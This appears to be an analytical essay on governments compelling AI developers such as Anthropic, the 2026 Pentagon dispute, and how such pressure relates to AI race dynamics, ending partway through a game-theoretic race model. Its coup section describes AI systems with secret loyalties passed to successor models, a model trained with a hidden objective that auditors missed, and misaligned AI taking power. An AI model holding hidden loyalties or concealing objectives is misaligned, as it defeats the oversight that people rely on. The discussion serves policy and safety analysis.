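# State compulsion of AI developers as a catastrophic risk, and its relation to the AI race

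## What state compulsion of an AI developer means

State compulsion of an AI developer means that a government uses orders, penalties or credible threats to make an AI company do something, or stop doing something, against the company's judgement. The companies that matter most here train "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments want these systems for intelligence work, cyber operations and military planning. The companies sell to governments, but they refuse some uses and withhold some products they consider unsafe, and officials do not always accept this.

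The definition applies whether the government or the company is right. It covers a government that forces a careless company to add a safeguard as well as one that forces a careful company to remove one. The worrying case is when the company has good grounds for its fear and the government overrules it anyway.

State compulsion is narrower than national-security pressure and soft nationalization. National-security pressure includes compulsion as well as contracts, security clearances, appeals to patriotism and informal requests. Soft nationalization is growing government control over AI developers that remain privately owned.

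### From purchase to seizure

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the formal seizure of a company as the extreme end of a continuum, and most of what governments do falls well short of that. Public debate, however, tends to go straight to nationalization.

At the mild end, a government is one of the developer's customers. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic developed Claude Gov, a version of its model Claude for national-security customers, with fewer restrictions than the civilian product. Anthropic chose which restrictions to loosen, and agencies were free not to buy it.

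A government can also ask a developer to cooperate, but a request can turn into compulsion. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) imagines a couple of officials who visit each leading laboratory, say the visit is unofficial, and explain that their bosses would like to follow its progress. The essay expects such visitors to mention possible legal consequences too, at which point the request starts to become compulsion. This can also happen with real requests. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day route for developers to show the government new models before release, and The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives now think officials expect them to use it.

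Ordinary regulation applies a general rule to a class of companies. In 2023, for example, the Biden administration required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about their large computing clusters. Such a rule can go against a company's judgement, in which case it is compulsion under the definition above. But it applies equally to competitors, and companies can read it before it takes effect. The United States has little regulation of this kind for frontier AI. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, describes bills that stalled repeatedly in committee.

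The next step on the scale is a threat. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Biden reporting rule rested on the same act, so we cannot judge how coercive a measure is by the statute behind it. Binding orders to a single company, such as export-control directives that forbid giving a technology to foreign nationals at home or abroad, belong at this point on the scale or beyond it.

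A penalty punishes the company for having refused. When Anthropic kept refusing, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars the supplier from certain contracts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and the secretary of war also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

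A government, like any customer, may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, which is different from penalizing the company. *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, distinguishes winding down a contract through ordinary procurement from invoking a rarely used security statute. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House whom Lee and colleagues cite, accepted that the government could drop Anthropic and even remove Claude from its supply chain, but he objected to the attempt to destroy the company. A workable test for a penalty is whether the measure restricts the company's dealings with others, as the ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors did. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court later upheld a narrower exclusion under a different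 statute, covering the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. That exclusion is closer to a customer's refusal to buy, although the Pentagon is a very large customer.

Seizure, the most extreme form of compulsion, means that the state takes the company or its models. No US government has done this to a frontier developer, but some people openly advocate it. The journalist Ackerman (2026) does so in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Partial ownership is more likely, since the Trump administration already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel and the president has shown interest in stakes in AI companies.

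The steps are easiest to see in the United States, where companies refuse publicly and sue. China's government can steer companies through party channels, model registration, security reviews and control over the allocation of computing power, and The Cairo Review argues that this gives it less need to seize one. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a Chinese developer is cooperating willingly or under compulsion, so the evidence on compulsion is skewed toward the United States.

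### Where a developer can put a safeguard

A safeguard is anything that limits what a model does. It can be part of the model's training, a filter around the model, or one of the terms on which the developer supplies the model. A government that wants to remove a safeguard has to do something different in each case.

The earliest limits on a model come from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In the method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, the developer trains the model against a written set of principles. These limits can't simply be switched off. A customer who wants them removed needs either the developer's engineers to retrain the model, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and engineers of its own. Lee and colleagues argue that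 the result would be a different system, rather than the same one without its restrictions, and that nobody could predict its behaviour well. This is somewhat overstated, because Claude Gov shows that a developer can train a version with looser limits and still vouch for it. The argument is stronger for a version that engineers make in a hurry, under orders, while believing it unsafe.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that scan a user's request or the model's answer and block what they classify as dangerous. Whoever runs the servers can switch a filter off for one customer without changing the model. Users can also get past filters with a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to evade a model's safeguards. US officials cited a jailbreak when they acted against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

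A developer's usage policy forbids customers from using its model in certain ways. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Because these limits are contractual, a government can challenge them without changing any software. It can insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use the model for anything the law permits, whatever the usage policy says.

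In practice the attacks overlap. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence in the appeals case included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and, separately, Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The majority connected the two, finding it reasonable to fear that a company with such terms might alter the model's design to enforce them.

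This difference affects how large the danger is. If officials strike out a contract term, the model stays the same and they have more freedom in using it, so any harm comes from how they use it. Ordering the developer to train a limit out of the model may make the model less reliable, which can cause harm even when the officials mean well.

### Race dynamics and catastrophic risk

Race dynamics are the tendency of competing developers or countries to cut safety because a rival might get ahead. Suppose two companies would each like three more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers and researchers to the other, so neither waits, although both would prefer that both did. AI companies describe their own position in much the same way. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that the heads of several leading developers called for common limits or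 regulation within hours of each other at the end of November 2026.

Countries can fall into the same trap, and they have no legislature above them to impose a common rule. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* warns that government involvement would turn a race between companies into one between states with a history of distrust and sometimes war. Compulsion and racing can therefore intensify each other, which is much of why people disagree about whether they are two risks or one.

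A catastrophic risk here means a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of self-government or permanent loss of human control over AI. Most effects of compulsion, such as a lost contract, a lawsuit or a worse product, fall far below that. Compulsion bears on catastrophic risk through its effect on safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place, and that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. If so, the risk also depends on anyone who can overrule those decisions. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and stands to benefit if people believe developers' choices deserve respect. But his essay gives equal weight to the societies that govern AI, and although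 he objects to particular uses of state power, he wants the US government to have legal authority to block dangerous releases.

### Three tests of distinctness

Officials who press an AI developer can nearly always cite a rival. During the dispute with Anthropic, a Pentagon official said, "We do have to be prepared for what China is doing." Almost every such act would count as part of the race if mentioning a rival were enough, and almost none would if any other motive ruled it out. To call state compulsion distinct from the race, we need a criterion that people can agree on before they look at the cases. Three tests can serve, one for the cause of the pressure, one for its effect and one for its remedy.

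The test of cause asks whether the pressure would arise without a rival.

- Pass: officials punish a developer because it criticised them in public.
- Fail: officials demand the removal of a safeguard only because a foreign army's model works without it.

The passing example is close to what Judge Rita Lin found in her August 2026 ruling for Anthropic. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Besides spite, a government could also be motivated by a wish to control who can use force. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that very capable AI on everyone's own hardware would erode the state's monopoly on violence, and a government would have reason to prevent that even with no foreign competitor.

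The test of effect asks whether the pressure does harm that racing would not do.

- Pass: a government obtains a model that carries out any official's instruction, and so loses the check that reluctant civil servants and soldiers used to provide.
- Fail: a government orders the release of a half-tested model, which then causes the same accident that a hurried company would have caused unprompted.

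LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that human officials may resist an abusive executive because they fear prosecution, care about their reputations and have consciences. An AI system built for perfect obedience would have none of these reasons, and it could do the work of an entire bureaucracy.

The test of remedy asks whether the pressure would survive the end of the race.

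- Pass: two rival powers sign and verify an agreement to slow down, and one of them goes on using its emergency powers to make developers build tools for domestic surveillance.
- Fail: officials drop their demand as soon as the agreement binds the other side.

Different tests can give different answers about the same case. A government may acquire a power because of a rival and keep it after the rival has gone. Such a case is separate from the race by the test of remedy, but not by the test of cause. Judgments about cause will rest on indirect evidence, such as what officials wrote at the time, because motives are mixed and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without China. The test of remedy matters most for deciding what to do, because a treaty that ends the race would not be enough if the pressure would outlast it.

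### Whether compulsion is likely, and whether it is dangerous

Much writing on governments and AI answers only one of these questions but is read as answering both. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* criticises people who picture the future of AI as a game between companies in which governments play little part. According to the essay, a company that won such a game would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly. To do that it would need control of every government, and governments would have no reason to allow that. This is a good reason to expect states to step in, but not to expect them to do harm.

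*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that governments will probably try to take control, but leaves open whether they will manage it in time. It treats whether this would be good as a separate question, with considerations on both sides. Government control could leave fewer independent projects, and so fewer chances of a reckless release or malicious use, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands and make the race between states more hostile. Compulsion might be common but mostly harmless if governments used it mainly to demand better security against theft. Even rare compulsion could matter a great deal if one order removed a safeguard from the world's most capable model.

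### How the question became practical

Until 2026, these questions came up mainly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenarios. In February the Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic, and in June government action led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The first case involved pressure for fewer limits on a model, and the second for more. There was no settled procedure in either case for deciding who should prevail. By early December Congress had not passed a law establishing one, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

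There are three positions on state compulsion of AI developers. The first is that it is a separate risk, whose causes and harms would remain even if nobody were racing. The second is that state pressure is one of the ways the race causes harm, so easing the race would ease most of the pressure. The third is that governments should have the final say, because Congress, the courts and the chain of command govern military conduct, rather than a supplier's contract. A Trump-aligned think tank sided with the Pentagon in court in November, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

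## The case that state compulsion is a risk of its own

The first position does not require officials to be reckless or malicious. It starts from how exposed the companies are. However careful a developer is, it keeps its offices, staff and computers in some country, and the government there has ways of making it give in. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. A frontier developer's safety commitments depend on the developer's own discretion.
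2. The state in which it works can override that discretion.
3. States want things from AI that differ from broad safety, such as military advantage, surveillance and secrecy, and people in office want to stay there.
4. So choosing a careful developer, or building one, does not secure careful use of what it makes.

The parts of this argument come from several writers, who do not all draw the same lesson from it. Its conclusion is modest and would hold even if governments overruled developers only rarely. Showing that the risk is catastrophic also requires explaining how the loss of a safeguard could lead to catastrophe.

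### Why a careful developer may not be enough

Most of the limits on frontier models are set by company policy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take over a country, compares the rules that could restrain AI systems. Laws are hard to pass and remove, while a company's internal policies are easier to adopt and drop. The paper rates contracts as more reliable, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Ten months later, the Pentagon tried to get Anthropic to change its terms. It did not succeed, but it could punish the company for keeping them.

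*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that American laws on exporting military technology are so broad that a developer would be foolish to answer an official's demand with "see you in court". The legal research behind this claim came from two chatbots, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 was more mixed. The company challenged the Pentagon's measures in court, winning one case and losing another. But neither case depended on export law, and when the government acted against Claude Fable 5 in June, the model did go out of service. The essay adds that courts look solid in peacetime, but that in a perceived crisis a government tends to do what it wants.

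A government that has agreed to a safeguard may later oppose it. A speaker at Stanford's Hoover Institution recounts that the Pentagon expanded Anthropic's contract in the summer of 2025, to as much as $200 million, and that the contract included limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Senate confirmed a new Pentagon official that autumn, and by February the Pentagon was threatening the company over those limits.

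A government can also get around one developer's refusal by going to another developer. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* says that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon a few hours after Anthropic refused, on terms that other developers could have too. This supports the argument's conclusion, since the Pentagon still had a supplier. But it is also a problem for the view that compulsion is the main danger, because a government with a willing supplier has no need to compel an unwilling one. Compulsion changes the outcome only if the reluctant developer has something the others lack, such as a much better model, or if every capable developer refuses. It could also matter indirectly, by frightening other developers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* suggests that any American company that kept quiet about the Pentagon's threat did so for fear of being next, though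 this is a guess about motives.

Some critics of Anthropic go further than the second premise. They hold that the state will inevitably crush a developer that sets conditions, so Anthropic was naive to try. The podcaster Robert Wiblin rejects this view. The argument requires only that a state can override a developer, and a developer may still win concessions. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this bargaining power as valuable. Its author had thought that one of the main routes to a good outcome was for laboratories to remain able to negotiate with the government after nationalization. The actions against Anthropic made that seem less likely to the author, at least under the current administration. Independence is a matter of degree, so how far the second premise holds depends on the company, the country and who is in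 office.

The third premise, about what states want, is the least secure. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* doubts that governments will act on the dangers of AGI out of moral duty. It expects them to act when they see AGI as a route to power, as they did with nuclear weapons, and it expects national-security officials to see this before elected politicians do. The state's aims can diverge from broad safety. A general who fears a first strike benefits from a system that acts quickly and doesn't object, and a security service benefits from reading everyone's messages. But generals also want weapons that work reliably, and the same essay describes governments as more patient than corporations. Companies' interests also differ from broad safety, since they need revenue. The premise therefore shows that a state will sometimes judge worse than a careful developer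 would, but not how often.

If the premises hold, some common plans for making AI safe look weaker. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* describes researchers who join a company because they think its people are the "good guys" and want them to win, or because they expect to have influence when it matters. On this argument, they lose that influence wherever the government exercises its own. Their work isn't wasted, though, because a careful developer decides which systems to build in the first place, and officials who want a more dangerous version have to find someone to make it.

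Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He reaches the same problem by asking whom an AI system should obey, and considers four candidates: the company that made the model, the person using it, the government, and the model's own values. He finds it unacceptable to leave control entirely to companies or entirely to the government. He puts his hope in political norms, like the taboo on nuclear weapons since 1945, backed by competition among several powerful actors. His essay thus supports the second and third premises, but he would not give developers the final say either.

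The argument so far would apply to almost any company. Governments can pressure a bank or a telephone maker in much the same way, and few people would call that a catastrophic risk. AI might be different because of what can happen after the government gets what it wants.

### An unreliable system in a high-stakes role

The most direct path to catastrophe is an accident. Officials may want to use a model for work in which a mistake could kill many people, such as directing weapons, even though its developer thinks it isn't reliable enough. One of Anthropic's two conditions reflected this concern. According to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, the company did not want its AI used in autonomous weapons before the technology was ready.

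The officials then overrule the developer or find another. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think war or the threat of it could overcome this caution. Commanders who believe their country's survival is at stake may see a badly tested system as the lesser evil and deploy it where nobody can catch its mistakes in time.

Next, the system has to fail badly and on a large scale. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers tend to make different ones. Davidson and colleagues raise a related worry that if AI systems design most military equipment in a hurry and reuse the same software, hackers could compromise most of it through a few flaws. They also point out that many safeguards against misuse work by reviewing a model's activity afterwards. This helps when an attacker needs many bad answers from the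 model, but in military use a single bad answer might be enough for a catastrophe. They conclude that armed forces shouldn't deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust than they were in 2025.

Even then, most failures would fall short of a catastrophe in the sense used here. A drone that strikes the wrong building kills people but does not put a whole society at risk. To cause a catastrophe, the system would need some control over weapons of mass destruction, or its error would have to set off fighting between powers that have them. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* warns of outcomes including an accidental nuclear exchange between racing governments.

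State compulsion may not lead to catastrophe, for several reasons. The developer may be wrong about its own model, in which case overruling it does no harm. Military testers may find the fault, or commanders may insist that a person confirm each strike. Officers also have a strong interest in equipment that works, because they will be the first to suffer if it doesn't.

One commenter on a repost of Amodei's February statement, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, suggests that training a model to help kill people might make it more interested in killing in general. The commenter reasons that nobody understands well what makes a model misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers did not intend, but gives no evidence for this particular effect. The risk would also apply to companies that supply the military willingly, and Amodei stresses in the statement that Anthropic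 had worked proactively to supply the Department of War.

Compulsion also makes it less clear who is responsible for an accident. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has led President Trump's AI task force since October 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This rule is reasonable for a company that made its own choices. But if the state had ordered the deployment over the company's objections, the rule would blame the party that tried to prevent the accident. Officials who expect someone else to be blamed have less reason to be careful.

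Of the three paths, this one least supports the view that compulsion is distinct from the race. Davidson and colleagues attribute most of the rush to military competition, and a company in a hurry could cause the same accident without a government order. They also mention emergencies that involve no rival, such as pandemics, natural disasters and political instability, in which a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly. Such pressure would pass the test of cause, but fear of a foreign enemy is a more likely reason to put an unready model in charge of weapons.

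### Secrecy and the loss of outside testing

A government that treats AI as a military secret can do harm even if it never orders anyone to misuse it. It may restrict who can work on a model, who can examine it and what staff may say about it. Outside researchers lose access, so a fault they would have found goes unnoticed, or a few insiders find it and cannot warn anyone. Meanwhile, the government relies on the model for more tasks, and the developer uses it to help build the next one. By the time the fault becomes apparent, people already depend on the model's work.

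A critique in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes how the first step might come about. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence may be only a few years away. According to the critique, if people believe that forecast, national-security agencies can justify almost anything that would get their own state to superintelligence first, such as nationalizing laboratories, limiting foreign researchers' role or banning some large models. These measures could stifle the collaboration that safety research needs.

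Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers to find it. Teams that could study the training data identified the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. This was one test on one model, but it suggests that auditors who see only the finished product can miss something important. Davidson and colleagues also think that if a single project dominated, nobody outside it might have the skill to audit its systems.

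Secrecy also has benefits, because a thief who steals a model gets all of its dangerous abilities and the developer can't take them back. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to guard their models much more closely, even from their own senior executives. Guarding a model from thieves is different from hiding its faults from critics, but a broad secrecy order could easily do both.

The path breaks if the government gives independent testers security clearances and lets them report to someone outside the project, if legislators insist on seeing the results, if an employee leaks them, or if the same fault turns up in a related model that the public can use. Governments can also force companies to disclose information. Clayton's task force, which has until early February 2027 to advise the president, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk. Clayton pointed to Anthropic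 agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. This kind of compulsion makes AI less secret, at least to the government. It is unclear whether outside researchers would see the reports, and the head of the task force also runs the country's intelligence agencies.

Companies keep secrets on their own. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no rule required developers to tell the public what models in purely internal use could do. But a government, unlike a company, can prosecute people who talk. Officials may want to use that power for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as hiding a failure or a surveillance programme from their own voters. State secrecy can therefore pass the test of cause, and to some extent the test of effect. However, it removes a chance to catch a fault in the model rather than creating the fault, so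 the size of the risk depends on how dangerous the models are to begin with.

### Coups that do not need soldiers

The third path ends with officials who seize power, or make themselves impossible to remove, because they no longer need other people's cooperation. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts from the ordinary coup.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few people. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. The plotters succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A leader who wants to stay in power illegally faces a similar obstacle in the civil service, where officials can refuse orders, delay them or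 talk to the press.

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations, even if no one was planning a coup when they entered service.

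AI systems could also have secret loyalties, so that a model might appear to serve the government as a whole while working for one person. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the loyalty could eventually reach military systems whose buyers didn't know about it. According to the report, company executives are the most likely source of secret loyalties, although government officials or foreign spies could also try to instill them.

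Finally, a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, which would give them better strategic advice, hacking and weapons design than anyone else. The report roughly estimates how many AI workers this could involve. The research group Epoch AI projects that the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power in 2030, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as the brain by then, that would be enough for between one million and ten billion AI workers. The range is so wide that the estimate shows only that the number could be very large. Officials could demand access to such a workforce on national-security grounds and deny it to others on the same grounds.

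State compulsion is not essential to every version of this story. Where it does play a part, five things have to happen:

1. AI becomes good enough to do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants.
2. The government uses it widely enough that it no longer depends on the people who did that work.
3. A leader wants the systems to put personal instructions above the law. The developer has trained them not to, or forbids that use, and the leader forces it to give way.
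4. The leader gives an order that human subordinates would have refused, for instance to arrest members of the legislature, and the systems carry it out.
5. Nobody has enough force to reverse this, and the new rulers use AI to keep themselves in power.

Davidson and colleagues accept that the first step needs AI far beyond what existed when they wrote. The second step could be enough even if it happened only in part, since some past coups required few soldiers. The third step would be harder for a leader if the government bought from several independent developers and if no single person commanded a large share of the military systems. Courts and legislators could also intervene if they found out in time.

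The fourth step is uncertain even for the person planning the coup. Armed forces are unlikely to train systems specifically for coups, so the plotter would have to guess how the systems would respond to an order unlike any in their training, and a wrong guess could be fatal. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI advisers could test the systems' loyalty in advance or find legal arguments to persuade them. Developers could make this harder by training systems to refuse illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal.

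The systems might also have aims of their own. In a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that people who use AI to seize power make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take that power, because they have to trust the system with force and can't easily use other people to control it. If so, the third path can lead to permanent loss of human control as well as to dictatorship. At the fifth step, other countries could still prevent a new regime from lasting forever, unless its lead in AI was large enough to dominate them too.

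A leader could also concentrate power more slowly, without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they don't use fully because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. Davidson and colleagues also compare AI to oil. Governments that live off oil revenue tend to become less accountable because they depend less on citizens' taxes, and revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. The leader could stay in office through elections that become increasingly hard to lose. This would require less advanced technology than a robot coup, which makes it more plausible, but it would also give opponents more time to organise.

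This whole argument is based on past coups and invented scenarios. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate the overall chance of an AI-enabled coup or how many leaders would attempt one. They call the risk significant if nobody acts, but believe that countermeasures could reduce it to a very low level. The argument is strongest in its account of how soldiers' and officials' ability to refuse orders protects democracy.

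### Whether compulsion is only a route to concentrated power

A sceptic could accept the whole of the third path and still deny that compulsion is the risk. The disaster is that one person or a small group holds unchecked power, which can happen without compulsion. The head of an AI company could gain that power by using secretly loyal systems against the government, or a president could gain it with the help of a willing developer.

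The state's power to compel may even help prevent the disaster. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require AI developers to test for secret loyalties, guard against misuse and accept more oversight. Enforcing those requirements on a company that objected would also be compulsion. A government that couldn't overrule a developer would also be unable to stop its chief executive from taking over.

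I think the sceptic is right about the harm. Path three leads to concentrated power, and compulsion is one cause of that power rather than a separate catastrophe. But it is an important cause, because the head of state who compels the developer already has legal authority, an army and a claim to be obeyed. If AI has taken over most of the work, a developer's refusal to supply an obedient system may be one of the few obstacles left, and compulsion removes it.

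The third path does much better than the other two at showing that compulsion is distinct from the race. Leaders have reasons to want loyal subordinates even without a foreign rival, and Davidson and colleagues expect some to automate government offices specifically to increase their own power, so this path passes the test of cause. It also passes the test of effect, because a company that merely hurries its product does not cause the loss of people who can refuse an order. Racing still contributes, because military competition is the most likely reason for armies to automate quickly.

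The clearest reason to treat racing and the danger of seized power as separate problems is that a remedy for the first can worsen the second. One way to end a race is to merge the competing projects into one under government control. Davidson and colleagues advise against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a single project makes a coup easier. An agreement between governments could create the same problem. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which the United States and China cooperate to keep AGI out of everyone else's hands. Anyone who seized control of one of the few remaining projects might be very hard to dislodge. Patel also counts on competition to keep any one actor from dominating.

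### The objection about scale

Nothing the US government has demanded so far comes close to a coup or a nuclear war. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two exceptions in a contract but agreed on much of the rest, since Anthropic was already supplying the department and was proud to do so. Someone who hears "catastrophic risk" and then reads about this dispute could fairly feel misled.

In Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful, and that today's autonomous weapons would do so little to protect civilians that using them would probably violate international law. A contract for "any lawful purpose" would therefore, at least arguably, already exclude both, and Anthropic's two exceptions would add nothing, which makes the dispute look smaller still.

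Astral Codex Ten gives two answers to this view: some lawful surveillance is probably harmful, and this particular department can't be relied on to obey the law. The second is a political judgement that supporters of the administration would reject, but it points to a problem that exists whoever is in office. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government first decides what is lawful, and if a programme is secret, a court may not rule on it for a long time. An explicit exception gives the developer grounds to refuse in the meantime.

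Patel accepts the point about scale almost entirely. He ranks mass surveillance only tenth among the frightening things a government could do with control of AI, so he treats the Anthropic dispute as a warning about worse cases to come. On this view, the dispute matters because it affects which side gets its way while the stakes are low. The clause the Pentagon wanted has no upper limit, so it would cover more as models improve. A clause that today affects the analysis of intercepted messages could one day affect systems that do the work of a police force.

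This answer has a weakness, because it relies on inferring large demands from small ones. A government that wants to read people's messages does not necessarily want to abolish elections, and officials might become more careful as the systems become more dangerous. The events of 2026 also set precedents in both directions, since the government showed that it would punish a developer for refusing, and a federal judge ruled that it had gone too far.

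The objection is therefore right about the present but much weaker about the future. The 2026 demands are good evidence for the second premise, that states can and will pressure developers, and modest evidence for the third, that states' aims differ from broad safety. The most serious of the three paths depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace soldiers and civil servants, and the demands provide very little evidence about whether it will.

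## The case that state pressure is part of the race

Supporters of the second position agree that governments can overrule AI developers and that the results could be terrible, but they see this as part of the AI race rather than a separate danger. They argue that a government makes its companies cut testing short because another country might get there first, just as a company cuts its own testing short because a competitor might launch first.

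American officials and their advisers often talk about AI as a race the country must win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a commission on China that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also quotes a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. An official who reasons like that will see a developer's request for three more months of testing as a threat to the country.

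Some classifications of AI risk already group companies and states together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the category "competitive dynamics" as covering "AI developers or state-like actors" that compete in a race and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The definition treats a state as one more competitor and does not mention states coercing developers, so we cannot tell from the experts' answers about this category whether they regard coercion as a different risk.

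### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also puts the argument in mathematical form. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

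Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The e stands for enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds the AI, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it by each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others, until no team would gain from reducing them further.

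The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to win, and in equilibrium no team takes precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
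|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams both make disaster more likely, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information does too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have neither reason. These patterns have exceptions. If µ and e are both low, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

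### Two teams that can see each other

The case most like the contest between the United States and China has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and the leader chooses a safety level s.

1. To win, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with probability s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it.
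2. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. The follower values that success at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e).
3. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. The leader can prevent this by keeping its safety no higher than Δ/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so if Δ/e is more than 1, the leader simply chooses 1.

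This agrees with the paper, which gives the top team's safety as Δ/e when that is less than 1, and as 1 otherwise.

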